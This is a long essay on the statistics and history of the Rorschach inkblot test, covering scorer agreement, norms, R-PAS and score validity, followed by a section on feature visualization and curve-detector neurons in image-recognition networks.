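John Exner, then at Long Island University, kept the ten cards. He had published a book on the existing systems in 1969, and in 1974 he combined features from them in *The Rorschach: A Comprehensive System*. It gave detailed rules for administration and scoring, and required examiners to record every answer word for word. It also supplied norms, the typical scores of ordinary people, though these later proved faulty.

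The book seemed to end a long quarrel. It let clinicians keep their test and gave rules and data to researchers who had called it unscientific. A board of the American Psychological Association praised Exner for the test's "resurrection". Viglione and Meyer, who defend the test, write that his system became dominant in the 1980s and 1990s.

Unlike Holtzman, Exner did not fix the number of answers. Many of his clinical indexes were not adjusted for that number, or were only partly adjusted, although some psychologists believed he had dealt with the problem by using ratios. One such ratio was the Egocentricity Index, which divides by the number of answers. Meyer found that Exner's Depression Index was related to questionnaire measures of depression only among patients who gave many answers. Meyer had earlier suggested asking everyone for exactly two answers per card, which would have kept Rorschach's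 blots, but his suggestion received little attention.

Exner's scoring standard seemed much more secure. According to a textbook that Wood and colleagues quote, he included no category unless agreement between scorers reached at least .85. For about twenty years, psychologists took this to mean they could rely on the scoring.

### What 85% agreement is worth

Wood and colleagues objected to how Exner measured agreement. In his book, Exner reported the percentage of answers on which scorers made the same decision, which ranged from 88% to 99% for the 32 scores in one table. When a code is rare, two scorers can agree that often without reading the answers, because both can mark the code absent almost every time.

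Their example was the code m, for something inanimate that moves, such as a swaying tree. It applies to about 5% of answers. If two scorers each assign the code at random to 5% of answers, both will use it on 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05) and neither will use it on 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95), so they will agree 90.5% of the time. Random scorers will reach 85% agreement on any code that they use on fewer than about 8% of answers.

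Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the agreement the scorers reached, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each scorer uses the code. The top of the fraction is the improvement over chance, and the bottom is the largest improvement possible. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

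Suppose that two scorers each use a code on 5% of answers and agree 92% of the time. Then

κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.015 / 0.095 ≈ 0.16

For 1,000 answers, these are the numbers behind the 92%:

| | Second scorer uses the code | Second scorer does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scorer uses the code | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| First scorer does not | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

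The scorers agree on 920 answers, but in 910 of those neither scorer gives the code. The first scorer gives the code to 50 answers, and the second gives it to only 10 of those. A clinician who interpreted the code would find it in mostly different answers depending on who scored them.

Exner's table reported 93% agreement on m in one study and 95% in another. With a 5% base rate, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.26 and 0.47. These kappas are rough estimates, because Wood and colleagues could not tell how Exner had calculated his percentages. They also could not easily check the research behind the system. They asked his training organisation, Rorschach Workshops, for 23 of the unpublished studies he cited in his books. The organisation replied that some were not in its files, and that it had never formally written up the others or could not release them.

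This was a strong objection to Exner's evidence, but it did not show that scorers disagreed about m. When Meyer and colleagues later calculated kappa for m, they got 0.80 for student scorers and 0.90 for experienced ones. A published reply to the critics, *A Comment on “The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach”*, conceded that researchers had examined the system less carefully than one might have wished.

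### Agreement on groups of codes

In 1997 Meyer answered the critics with a meta-analysis that pooled 16 studies from the *Journal of Personality Assessment*. He used the percentages reported in the studies to estimate kappa for ten groups of codes, which he called segments. All the determinants formed one segment, for example, and all the contents another. The estimates ran from .72 to .96, with a median of .89.

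Meyer considered this a strict test, because two scorers counted as agreeing on an answer only if they matched on every code in the segment. Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal (1997), in *The Reliability of the Comprehensive System for the Rorschach*, called his statistical procedure unsound and objected that he had not measured the reliability of individual scores, which are what clinicians interpret. Meyer (1997), in *Thinking Clearly About Reliability*, replied that they relied on a limited part of the literature.

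The critics were right that high agreement on a whole segment can hide poor agreement on one of its codes. If two scorers each use a code on 1% of answers, but never on the same answers, the code is useless. Yet it causes disagreement on only 2% of answers, so agreement on the whole segment could still be 98%. Among the student scorers that Meyer and colleagues studied in 2002, kappa was 0.74 for the whole content segment but 0.26 for one code in it, Human Experience. The code was rare, so 0.26 is an imprecise estimate. Experienced scorers reached 0.97. Meyer had acknowledged in 1997 that his method would not identify particular scoring rules that caused trouble.

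They were wrong about his formula. Meyer and colleagues compared its estimates with exact kappas in five data sets. The average difference was less than 0.005, and no estimate was off by more than 0.06.

### The intraclass correlation

Kappa, as the critics used it, applies to yes-or-no decisions about single answers. Clinicians mostly interpret totals, such as the number of m answers in a protocol, and for these a difference between 8 and 9 matters much less than one between 2 and 9. Researchers therefore use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored. Meyer and colleagues used a version with this formula:

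ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

MSB, the mean square between protocols, is large when different people's protocols get very different scores. MSW, the mean square within protocols, is large when different scorers give the same protocol different scores. The number of scorers per protocol is k. If the scorers agree on every protocol, MSW is zero and the ICC is 1.

The ICC depends on the people tested as well as on the scorers. In one data set, five clinicians scored each of 19 protocols. These are the results for two of the codes:

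| Code | MSB | MSW | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape first, colour second (FC) | 11.23 | 0.38 | .85 |
| Shape first, shading second (FY) | 1.44 | 0.39 | .35 |

The clinicians disagreed by almost the same amount on both codes. The ICC for FY is much lower because these 19 patients differed little in how often they used shading, so small disagreements between scorers made up most of the variation. In a larger set of 219 protocols, where patients differed more, the ICC for FY was .90. Tinsley and Weiss had already distinguished agreement from reliability in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* (1975). Scorers who nearly always give the same number as each other may still be unable to tell patients apart.

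### Two scorers and forty protocols

Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2001), in *Coming to Grips With Negative Evidence for the Comprehensive System*, quote a defender of Exner's system who wrote in 1995 that every variable in it had shown substantial agreement between scorers. Marvin Acklin and three colleagues published a direct test in 2000. Two graduate students in clinical psychology, each with advanced training and at least three years' experience of coding, scored 20 protocols from patients and 20 from non-patients. Acklin and colleagues calculated an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for each of about 95 scores.

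The median ICC was in the low .80s in both groups, and the values ranged from about .20 to 1.0. About half of the scores had ICCs below .85, although psychologists had believed that every score exceeded that level. The widely used Schizophrenia Index had ICCs of .45 and .56 in the two groups. An ICC of .45 means that more than half of the variation in the scores came from something other than differences between the people tested.

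Acklin and colleagues considered agreement between scorers acceptable if it was above .60. Lilienfeld and colleagues replied that .60 may be enough for research that compares groups, but that there was good reason to doubt scores with agreement below .80 when assessing an individual client. Agreement between scorers on the parts of the Wechsler intelligence test is at least .90, with a median of about .95. The stricter standard is more reasonable for a test that psychologists used in custody disputes and criminal cases.

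### Eight sets of protocols

Meyer and colleagues, including Exner, published a much larger study in 2002. They calculated ICCs for 165 scores in eight sets of protocols. For three of the sets, they compared the original scoring with a version in which a computer had replaced the codes for some answers with wrong ones. Their medians exclude scores that occurred in fewer than 1 in 100 answers.

| Scoring compared | Protocols | Median ICC |
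|---|---|---|
| Students | 66 | .85 |
| Experienced researchers | 65 | .96 |
| Clinicians who had attended Exner's training | 19 | .97 |
| Clinicians in everyday work, against researchers | 69 | .95 |
| The four sets above, combined | 219 | .93 |
| Original against a copy with 10% of answers miscoded | 57 | .95 |
| Original against a copy with 20% miscoded | 57 | .89 |
| Original against a copy with 30% miscoded | 57 | .82 |

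Meyer and colleagues concluded that the critics' claims of poor reliability were mistaken. Their figures for experienced scorers support this conclusion, but their results for students hardly differ from Acklin's. The students' median was .85, so about half of the scores fell below .85, as Acklin had also found. The average ICCs were also close (.82 for these students, against .78 and .80 in Acklin's two groups). Much of the remaining dispute was about what to call such numbers. Meyer and colleagues followed a convention under which any ICC above .74 is "excellent".

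The miscoded protocols suggest that this label is generous, since their median of .82 counts as excellent even though the computer had given wrong codes to three answers in ten. Totals can still agree closely despite so many errors because random mistakes tend to cancel out. If a scorer wrongly adds a code to one answer and wrongly omits it from another, the total for that code stays the same. Two scorers could even each count three answers led by shape and three led by colour while disagreeing on all six.

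Consistent mistakes don't cancel out. One patient gave eight sexual answers, and both students coded the sexual content every time. But one always added the code for a part of the human body, while the other always added the code for anatomy. That single protocol lowered the ICC for anatomy from .86 to .61.

Meyer and colleagues also argued that studies with only 20 protocols, like each of Acklin's groups, can make agreement between scorers look worse than it is. They drew 100 random samples of 20 from their 219 protocols and recalculated every ICC. For rare codes, the ICCs from these samples were often far too low. But small sample size doesn't explain Acklin's figures for the Schizophrenia Index. Its ICC was .87 in the full set, and the lowest value in any of the 100 samples was .61, above Acklin's .45 and .56. Acklin's scorers probably applied some rules differently from each other, or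 the people he tested differed less than psychiatric patients do.

### Everyday scoring and the meaning of a code

The scorers in most of these studies knew that they were taking part in research. Wood and colleagues called agreement under these conditions ideal reliability and distinguished it from field reliability, the agreement between ordinary practitioners under normal time pressure. The best early evidence on field reliability came from Exner himself, who in 1988 gave scoring quizzes to more than 300 people who had attended his workshops. He found error rates from about 15% for determinants to about 27% for the codes that record odd or illogical speech and similar features. He warned that interpretations based on such scoring would be misleading and sometimes "totally wrong". The next editions of his books did not mention the results.

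Agreement was much more encouraging for the 69 protocols that clinicians had scored in their everyday work, with a median ICC of .95. However, these protocols all came from one psychiatric hospital in Massachusetts, where the two researchers who rescored them worked. Clinicians elsewhere may have had less training or less time. Meyer and colleagues warned that reliable scoring depends on the scorer's skill and that nobody becomes a reliable scorer just by adopting the system.

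Scorers in such studies also work from the same written record, so the studies can't detect differences in how examiners question people or write down their answers. When Wood and colleagues wrote in 1996, nobody had studied whether clinicians using Exner's system recorded answers word for word. Researchers had also tested only about 40% of the system's variables to see whether people get similar scores when they retake the test.

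Even perfect agreement between scorers would not show that the codes were interpreted correctly. In his 1991 guide, Exner told clinicians that a single reflection answer indicated a narcissistic element at the centre of a person's self-image. He also wrote that a single mention of food, such as a Thanksgiving turkey already eaten, meant the person would be unusually dependent on others. Scorers can easily agree that an answer mentions food, but Wood and colleagues found little published evidence that people who give such answers are dependent.

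Some of these meanings were as old as the test. Rorschach suspected that people who interpreted the white spaces were troublemakers. More than eighty years later, Scientific American's *What's Wrong with This Picture?* (2005) described psychologists who still took such answers as a sign of a negative, contrary streak. By then they had precise rules for deciding whether an answer used the white space.

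## 1999 to 2026: norms, revised scoring and which inkblot scores held up

A clinician who counts three white-space answers in a protocol needs norms to know whether three is a lot. Meyer, Erdberg and Shaffer (2007), in *Toward International Normative Reference Data for the Comprehensive System*, combined results from ordinary adults in 17 countries, who gave 2.5 such answers on average. Two in five gave three or more, so three is not unusual.

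Norms also supply one of the numbers in Bayes' rule, because the share of ordinary people who show a sign is roughly its false alarm rate. Take reflection answers, which Exner read as a mark of narcissism. Suppose that 5% of clients are narcissistic and that 60% of those clients give a reflection (both numbers are invented). According to Exner's norms, 7% of ordinary people give one too. The probability that a client who gives a reflection is narcissistic is then

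(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.07) ≈ 0.31

If the true figure for ordinary people is 29%, the probability falls to about 0.10.

### Ordinary adults who looked disturbed

The 29% comes from a 1999 study by Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian. They tested 123 adults in California who were not psychiatric patients. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that about one in six scored in the pathological range of Exner's Schizophrenia Index. Graduate students gave the tests, and one defender of the Rorschach doubted that they had enough experience to produce a reference sample.

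Wood, Nezworski, Garb and Lilienfeld then pooled 32 other studies of non-patients, more than half of them dissertations, and compared 14 scores with Exner's norms. All 14 differed, and the overall effect was to make ordinary people look ill. Garb, Wood and colleagues (2005), in *Roots of the Rorschach controversy*, give the example of X−%, the share of a person's answers that fit the blot badly. Clinicians treat a high X−% as a sign of psychotic thinking. Exner's norms gave an average of 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Fifteen of the pooled samples reported the score, and every one of them was above 0.07, with an overall average of 0.19. In standard deviations, the gap is

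(0.19 − 0.07) / 0.05 = 2.4

Someone who gives 21 answers, four of which fit badly, has an X−% of 0.19. That score is average among the volunteers, but under Exner's norms it would be higher than about 99% of people's scores, if scores follow a bell curve.

Hamel and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested schoolchildren who had no known history of mental health problems and whose parents' ratings suggested they were healthier than average. By Exner's norms, the children's distortion of reality and faulty reasoning seemed to "approach psychosis".

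In 2001 Exner disclosed another fault: the norm sample of 700 adults described in his early 1990s books contained only 479 people, 221 of whom he had accidentally counted twice. He added 121 old protocols to bring the total to 600. The mistake damaged confidence in his data, but it probably didn't cause the discrepancies, because the average X−% was still 0.07 after he removed the duplicates.

Faulty norms had also misled researchers. In a 1994 book, Gacono and Meloy compared prisoners who had antisocial personality disorder with Exner's norms and concluded that the prisoners were narcissistic, anxious and out of touch with reality. Wood and colleagues point out that ordinary Americans show the same pattern when compared with those norms. Gacono and Meloy had reported, from a single group of at most 43 prisoners, that reflections distinguished psychopaths from other prisoners. Nine of ten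 later studies found no significant relationship between reflections and psychopathy.

### How defenders explained the gap

Meyer (2001), in *Evidence to Correct Misperceptions About Rorschach Norms*, offered a good explanation for part of the discrepancy. Scorers use a table to decide whether an answer fits the blot, and Exner had revised the tables. Meyer found that only about half of the answers listed as good fits in the 1974 edition still counted as good in the 1995 edition. Exner had scored his norm sample under older rules, so its members looked more accurate than people scored later.

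This explains why the norms were wrong for X−%, but they were still unsafe to use, because a clinician in 2000 would score a client under the new tables and compare the result with people scored under the old ones. The new tables also can't explain why the norms were wrong for reflections, since Meyer found no change in the scoring examples for them.

Meyer also argued that Exner's volunteers were healthier than average. Exner had recruited 69% of them through their jobs and another 25% through groups such as the Audubon Society, and Meyer believed that none had ever had mental health treatment. Garb and colleagues asked Exner, who told them that 15% to 20% had sought help, including grief counselling and advice about work. They also noted that nobody had described the sample as unusually healthy until its norms were criticized.

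It is also unlikely that people had become much more disturbed since Exner collected his data. Meyer compared this possibility to the rise in average intelligence test scores, which has been large enough that publishers must keep recalculating what counts as normal. But if psychotic thinking had risen by more than two standard deviations, many more people would have been hospitalized. Exner himself had also already found reflections in 35% of a small group of college students in 1969.

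Meyer had better grounds for criticising the 32 studies. In one, the researchers had deleted about half of each person's answers. In another, the people tested wore electrodes and had to keep as still as possible. He preferred a set of 2,125 protocols from nine countries. Across 69 scores, the people in this set looked on average only about 0.4 standard deviations less healthy than Exner's norm sample, so he concluded that the norms did not exaggerate illness. However, an average over 69 scores can hide very large errors in a few of them, and clinicians interpret scores individually. The average X−% in this set was 0.19, the same as the critics had found.

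Outside opinion mostly favoured the critics. Wood and Nezworski (2001), in *Problems with the norms of the Comprehensive System for the Rorschach*, list three commentaries that agreed the norms had serious problems and two, by Exner and Meyer, that did not. One outside commentary, *The Best and the Worst of Us?*, found the critique compelling and described a systematic error that led clinicians to identify illness that might not be there.

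### Norms from 17 countries

By 2007, Meyer, Erdberg and Shaffer had combined 21 samples of adults, 4,704 protocols in all, into norms meant to replace the old ones. They gave each country equal weight. The average X−% was again 0.19, and 25% of people gave at least one reflection. Adults in different countries scored similarly on nearly everything. A new sample of 450 Americans, which Exner had collected himself, stood out most, with answers that fitted the blots unusually well. Meyer and colleagues advised clinicians to use the international figures.

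Meyer and colleagues could not do the same for children. Their 31 samples of children and adolescents came from only five countries and varied widely. In Japan, researchers had to discard 43% of the protocols because the children gave fewer than 14 answers even on a second attempt. The Japanese team also generally scored an answer as a bad fit if it was missing from the tables, which made the children look much more disturbed. Meyer and colleagues discouraged clinicians from using many of the scores to judge whether a child was ill.

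### The Rorschach Performance Assessment System

Exner died in 2006, and about two years later his heirs decided not to develop his system further. In 2011, four members of his research council and a forensic psychologist, Robert Erard, published a replacement called the Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS). One of the four, Joni Mihura of the University of Toledo, had begun reviewing the evidence for each score to be sure she was teaching her students the right thing. According to the University of Toledo (2015), that review became the main basis for the new system.

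R-PAS keeps Rorschach's ten cards but controls the number of answers more closely. Examiners ask for two or three answers per card. If someone gives only one, the examiner prompts them for another, and if they give four, the examiner takes the card back and reminds them how many to give (Mihura and Meyer, 2018, *Introduction to R-PAS*). Most people should therefore give between 20 and 30 answers. If each answer again has a 5% chance of being morbid, the chance of at least one morbid answer is 64% for someone who gives 20 and 79% for someone who gives 30. This gap is smaller than the one between 14 and 28 answers, but it remains. Many R-PAS scores are also percentages of a person's answers, which further reduces the effect of how many answers they give.

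The scoring program compares each client with international norms and reports the result on a scale like an IQ test's, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. It prints 35 scores with good research support on one page and 25 with less support on another (Burin, Pignolo and colleagues, 2019, *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion*). Reflections and the Egocentricity Index are not on the page of well-supported scores. Ales, Meyer and colleagues (2022) write in *Can the Rorschach be Administered Remotely?* that R-PAS has eliminated every score without scientific support.

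Some old interpretations survive in a narrower form. Exner had one code for any use of white space, which R-PAS splits in two. Psychologists still interpret a white lamp seen in the gap between patches of ink as a sign of independence, inventiveness or opposition, but they interpret a dark face with white eyes as a sign of mental effort. Food answers now count towards a broader score for dependency. Mihura and Meyer warn that the R-PAS composite score for suicide risk produces many false positives, as Meehl and Rosen would have expected for such a rare event.

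R-PAS researchers have a second person code some of the records to check agreement, which can reveal careless scoring. In a 2012 study, two people coded 50 randomly chosen records, and the median intraclass correlation was 0.92. Some studies also prevent examiners from steering the test towards the answer they expect, by hiding the result that the inkblot scores are supposed to predict. Burin and colleagues, for example, looked for personality traits that go with the rubber hand illusion, in which people start to feel that a fake hand is their own. The researchers who gave the inkblots to the 96 students did not know how the students had responded to the illusion, and the team scored neither test until it had collected all the data.

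### Sixty-five scores

Mihura, Meyer and two colleagues published the full review as *The validity of individual Rorschach variables* (2013). For each of the 65 main scores in Exner's system, they pooled the published studies that compared the score with evidence from outside the test, such as a psychiatric diagnosis or an observer's rating. They graded each score by its average correlation (r) with that evidence, the statistical significance of that correlation, and how many unpublished studies with no effect it would take to overturn the result.

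| Support | Number of scores | Lowest correlation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 13 | .33 |
| Good | 17 | .21 |
| Modest | 10 | .15 |
| Little or none | 13 | none |
| No relevant studies | 12 | none |

(Ales and colleagues give the number with excellent or good support as 26 rather than 30.)

The best-supported scores mostly concerned how people perceive and think. They included the Perceptual-Thinking Index, which combines answers that fit the blot badly with signs of illogical thought, and a score for answers that relate separate objects, such as two birds sitting on a branch. The weakest were mostly very rare codes or newer scales, including the Egocentricity Index. Nearly forty years after Exner published his system, 12 of its main scores had no relevant published test of validity.

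"Excellent" here means by the standards of psychological tests. A correlation of .33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in whatever the score is supposed to measure, and the average of .27 accounts for about 7%. A valid score still needs accurate norms, because adding the same amount to everyone's score can put healthy people past the cutoff for illness without changing the score's correlation with a diagnosis.

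The average correlation with people's own descriptions of themselves was only .08. Defenders of the test can accept this, because they think inkblots reveal things that people don't know or won't admit. Wood and colleagues had already objected to that argument in 2001, pointing out that researchers, including Meyer, had once predicted that the scores would match questionnaires and changed their view only after studies failed to show it. The objection is fair, but it doesn't address the correlations with outside evidence.

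### The moratorium and its partial withdrawal

In 1999, Garb called for a moratorium on many uses of the Rorschach in clinics and courts until research showed which scores were valid for which purposes. Three prominent defenders compared the critics' attacks to book burning and accused them of seeking a "death penalty" for the test. Garb and colleagues replied that a moratorium is temporary by definition, and that they had endorsed the use of scores with good evidence and adequate norms.

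The 2013 review provided much of the evidence Garb had asked for. In their response, *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices* (2015), Wood, Garb and three colleagues accepted that four categories of scores, which they called the cognitive quartet, were related to cognitive ability, cognitive impairment and disordered thought. Burin and colleagues quote them as withdrawing the moratorium "so far as it applies to the Cognitive Quartet of Rorschach scores".

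This was less of a reversal than it may seem, because several of the same critics had concluded in a 2000 review that odd speech and badly fitting answers were related to schizophrenia. Mihura, Meyer and colleagues, who conducted the 2013 study, described the concession more broadly. Their 2015 paper, *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses*, said that the critics had removed their recommendation for a moratorium on the applied use of the Rorschach, but did not mention that the withdrawal covered only the quartet.

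The two sides also disagreed about unpublished research. The critics suspected that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so they added dissertations to the analyses of four other scores, and the correlations fell. Mihura and colleagues replied that the critics had made errors in the data, left out studies and relied on poor dissertations. They also pointed out that the critics reported no agreement statistics for their own coding decisions, although they had demanded them from everyone else. The critics' suspicion was reasonable, because Lilienfeld and colleagues had found much larger effects in published than in unpublished research on using projective tests to detect child sexual abuse, but the question remains open for these four scores.

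Mihura's group also faced objections from the other direction. *On Conducting Construct Validity Meta-Analyses for the Rorschach*, by Mihura, Meyer and colleagues, replied to two psychologists, Tibon Czopp and Zeligman, who had endorsed the review's favourable findings but criticised the same method when it found 13 scores unsupported.

Psychologists still disagree about whether the test belongs in court. In 2022 Areh and colleagues concluded that it did not meet the standards for legal use, and its defenders replied that Areh's group had overlooked most of the previous twenty years of research. R-PAS had more than 9,000 registered account holders that year. According to the University of Toledo's *Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS)*, Mihura and Meyer have been working on a short version of the test for assessing psychosis. This version would focus on the kind of score that both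 sides accept.

### Agreement and validity compared

If agreement between scorers were a good guide to validity, the scores that survived should have been the ones that scorers found easiest to code. The 2007 norms project measured agreement with iota, a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. These are its results for the codes behind four of the scores that the 2013 review singled out as strong or weak:

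| What scorers judged | Agreement | Score that uses it | Support in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person saw a pair | .91 | Egocentricity Index | among the weakest |
| What the person saw | .85 | Isolation Index | among the weakest |
| How the parts of an answer were organised | .83 | Synthesized Response | among the strongest |
| How well the answer fitted the blot | .72 | Perceptual-Thinking Index | among the strongest |
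| Odd speech and logic | .67 | Perceptual-Thinking Index | among the strongest |

Four scores are too few to show that low agreement goes with high validity, and there is no reason it should. Scorers who agreed only by chance could not produce a valid score. But low agreement did not limit the validity of most scores. Lilienfeld and colleagues note that a score's validity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If we take .67 as a rough measure of reliability, the limit is about .82, far above the .33 that counted as excellent. Raising agreement from .67 to .91 would have raised this limit, but none of these scores was close to it.

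Exner's detailed rules as a whole also made little difference to how much the answers revealed about people. Wood and colleagues reanalysed a 1999 meta-analysis, leaving out studies that had used his faulty norms for comparison. The average validity of his scores was .24, against .25 for other ways of scoring the Rorschach. Without weighting studies by size, the figures were .27 and .22.

The scores that held up are also based on direct examples of what they are meant to measure. When someone gives confused reasons for seeing a bat, the confusion is itself an example of disordered thinking, so the clinician only has to assume that the person also thinks this way elsewhere. A clinician who treats seeing a reflected tree as a sign of narcissism needs a theory connecting the two, or is perhaps relying only on the myth of Narcissus, who fell in love with his reflection. That connection resembles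 the one between odd eyes and suspicion in the Chapmans' experiments.

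## 2009 to 2024: researchers read feature images and defend the practice

In 2009 Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent, at the University of Montreal, introduced the idea of synthesising an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. They used almost no regularisation. When other researchers applied the idea to larger networks, they mostly got noise. *Feature Visualization* partly explains why. Many networks shrink an image as they process it, by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones. This leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, the list of small pixel changes that would raise the activation. Researchers synthesise the image by following the gradient, so the checkerboard ends up in the image.

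In June 2015, three Google employees published *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which contained pictures that people could recognise. They started from noise and synthesised an image that a network would classify as a banana. This worked badly until they also required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as in photographs. When they used another network to synthesise images of dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They guessed that none of the network's training images showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

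The method that became known as DeepDream started from a photograph. Its inventors picked a layer and changed the photograph to increase whatever activity it already produced there. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, the change made it look more like one, which raised the activity further, until a detailed bird appeared. They wrote that a network could "over-interpret" an image, much as children find shapes in clouds. Here the network is in the position of the person taking an inkblot test. It produced birds because it was trained mostly on pictures of animals, and a network trained on pictures of places produced buildings.

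By 2017 confidence was high. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert announced *Feature Visualization* on Google's research blog, they wrote that they could visualise what every neuron in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) detects. Four months later, when members of the group announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, they wrote that the earlier work had left out the important matter of how these neurons affect what the network does.

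### How regularisers made pictures easier to name

Most of the progress between 2009 and 2017 came from better regularisers. One of the simplest, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. In a basic form it is

R(x) = λ Σ [(x_{i,j} − x_{i+1,j})² + (x_{i,j} − x_{i,j+1})²]

where x_{i,j} is the brightness of the pixel in row i and column j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A checkerboard is very expensive under this rule, but so is a sharp edge. With λ at 1, a jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring pixels costs 1, whereas the same change spread over ten equal steps costs 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. The search will therefore tend to draw a soft edge even for a unit that responds best to a sharp one.

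Other methods have different side effects.

| Method | What it does to the picture | How it can mislead a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing penalty or blurring | removes fine noise | also removes real edges and fine texture |
| Shifting, rotating and rescaling the picture slightly at each step | keeps only patterns that survive small movements | may hide a response that depends on exact alignment |
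| Searching in a form where pixel colours and positions are uncorrelated | produces smoother pictures, and sooner | may favour one of several pictures that would activate the unit |
| Searching only among the images a generator network can make | produces realistic objects | may add objects that the generator learned |

*Feature Visualization* arranges these methods on a spectrum. At one end, with no regulariser, the pictures are free of misleading correlations but show little about how the unit behaves on real images. At the other end are real photographs, which contain such correlations because, for example, birds often appear with branches. The article's pictures fall between the two. At each of 2,560 steps, the program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again.

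Regularisers help because nobody can label a picture of noise, and a network seldom meets such noise in use. But each regulariser also pushes the picture towards things people can name. How recognisable a picture is therefore depends on the regulariser as well as the unit, and a reader who feels surer of a label after switching to a stronger regulariser may have learned nothing more about the unit. It would be safer to make the picture in several ways and trust only what appears in all of them.

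In the same article, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also warn that asking for several different pictures of a unit can reveal more of what it responds to, but can also produce unrelated details, such as eyes. This weakens the argument that whatever appears in a synthesised image is there because it made the neuron fire more. They also made pictures for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. These often seemed interpretable, though less often than pictures for single neurons. So a picture that seems to mean something is weak evidence that its unit is a natural one to study.

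### Ten curve neurons

Olah and colleagues, who did much more than read feature images, gave the best defence of the practice. They compared their work to early microscopy, noting that Robert Hooke's drawings of cells changed biology even though they were qualitative. After studying individual neurons for thousands of hours, the team believed that most neurons, or at least most directions, could be understood. They knew that many other researchers doubted this, so they picked curve detectors as a test case because curves are easy to draw and only slightly more complicated than the edges that everyone agreed networks detect.

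In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 and separated four claims that people often treat as one: the neurons respond to curves themselves, not to something that accompanies curves; they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; they have no important second function; and together they cover every orientation.

The researchers began with synthesised images, which always showed curves, even when they tried to produce several different ones. They described reading such images as a bit of a skill. A practised reader notices that the two sides of the curve have opposite colours and that small lines stick out from it at right angles. The researchers called these lines "combing" and left the cause open. The lines might reflect wheel spokes and clock markings, help the network detect fur, or be a side effect of how the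 network builds curve detectors.

Next, Cammarata and colleagues looked at photographs. Many of those that most strongly activated neuron 379 showed clocks, so a reader who saw only the top photographs might well have labelled it a clock detector. The team instead sampled photographs from the whole range of activation. Strong activations came with clear curves, and weak ones with flattened or slightly rotated curves. Activations near zero came mostly with straight lines, and the most negative ones with curves facing another way.

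To check this impression, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into four groups, without seeing how strongly each image had activated the neuron. The groups were curve, imperfect curve, unrelated, and curve in an opposing direction, and they matched different ranges of activation well. However, the sorting was not blind to the hypothesis, because he knew what the neuron was supposed to detect and defined the groups by comparison with its synthesised image.

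However, most of the images he had labelled as curves came from the range where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. Base rates can produce this even if the neuron is an excellent curve detector. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it fires strongly on 1 image in 10,000, always at a curve, and that the labeller marks 1% of the other images as curves, some by mistake. Among 10,000 images, there will be one curve that activates the neuron strongly and about 100 images labelled as curves that don't.

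Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by its size. If p(a) is how often activation a occurs, its contribution to the neuron's average output is a × p(a). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output. They attributed the other 45%, which came from images labelled as something else, to labelling errors and occasional misfires. To support this explanation, they multiplied the activations in the previous layer by the weights leading to neuron 379, and synthesised pictures of the result. Many of the supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain faint curves, and the researchers suggested that the neuron was better than a person at finding curves.

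It may be, but this step uses feature images to settle a disagreement about a feature image. Cammarata had also looked at so many curves that he started seeing afterimages and could not always tell a faint curve from an illusion. A second labeller who did not know the hypothesis would have made the check much stronger.

The drawn stimuli avoid this difficulty because the researchers knew what each drawing contained. They varied the orientation and tightness of artificial curves and measured the neurons' response. The best drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. None of the drawings contained a clock. Filling in the shapes or changing their colours made little difference. When the team drew angles and gradually rounded them off, the neurons responded more strongly at each step, which counts against the idea that they respond to any shape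 with the right orientation. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since some barely visible changes in a curve altered the response by several standard deviations.

The team plotted the results of its tests with rotated photographs as tuning curves, which show how a neuron's response changes as an image turns. Each neuron's graph had a bump around one orientation. The bumps left some gaps, partly filled by other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations.

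The weights provided evidence that did not depend on any set of images. Olah and colleagues describe the connections to each full curve detector from simpler ones in an earlier layer. The positive weights lie along the shape of a curve, so the full detector adds up small pieces of curve in the right places. Pieces facing the opposite way have negative weights. In later layers, units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would expect.

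Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used this explanation to build replacement neurons by setting the weights of a small network by hand. The team showed the network the same drawn curves, and its neurons responded much like the trained ones across a range of sizes and orientations. A vague or lucky label would not have been enough, because someone who knows only that a neuron responds to round things doesn't know which weights to set.

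Each method could mislead in a different way. The photographs might contain clocks as well as curves, the synthesised images might reflect the regulariser, and a person sorting images might see what he expected. It would be a strange coincidence if all these errors pointed to curves and the weights did too. Agreement between these methods is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement between clinicians who read the same drawings with the same associations.

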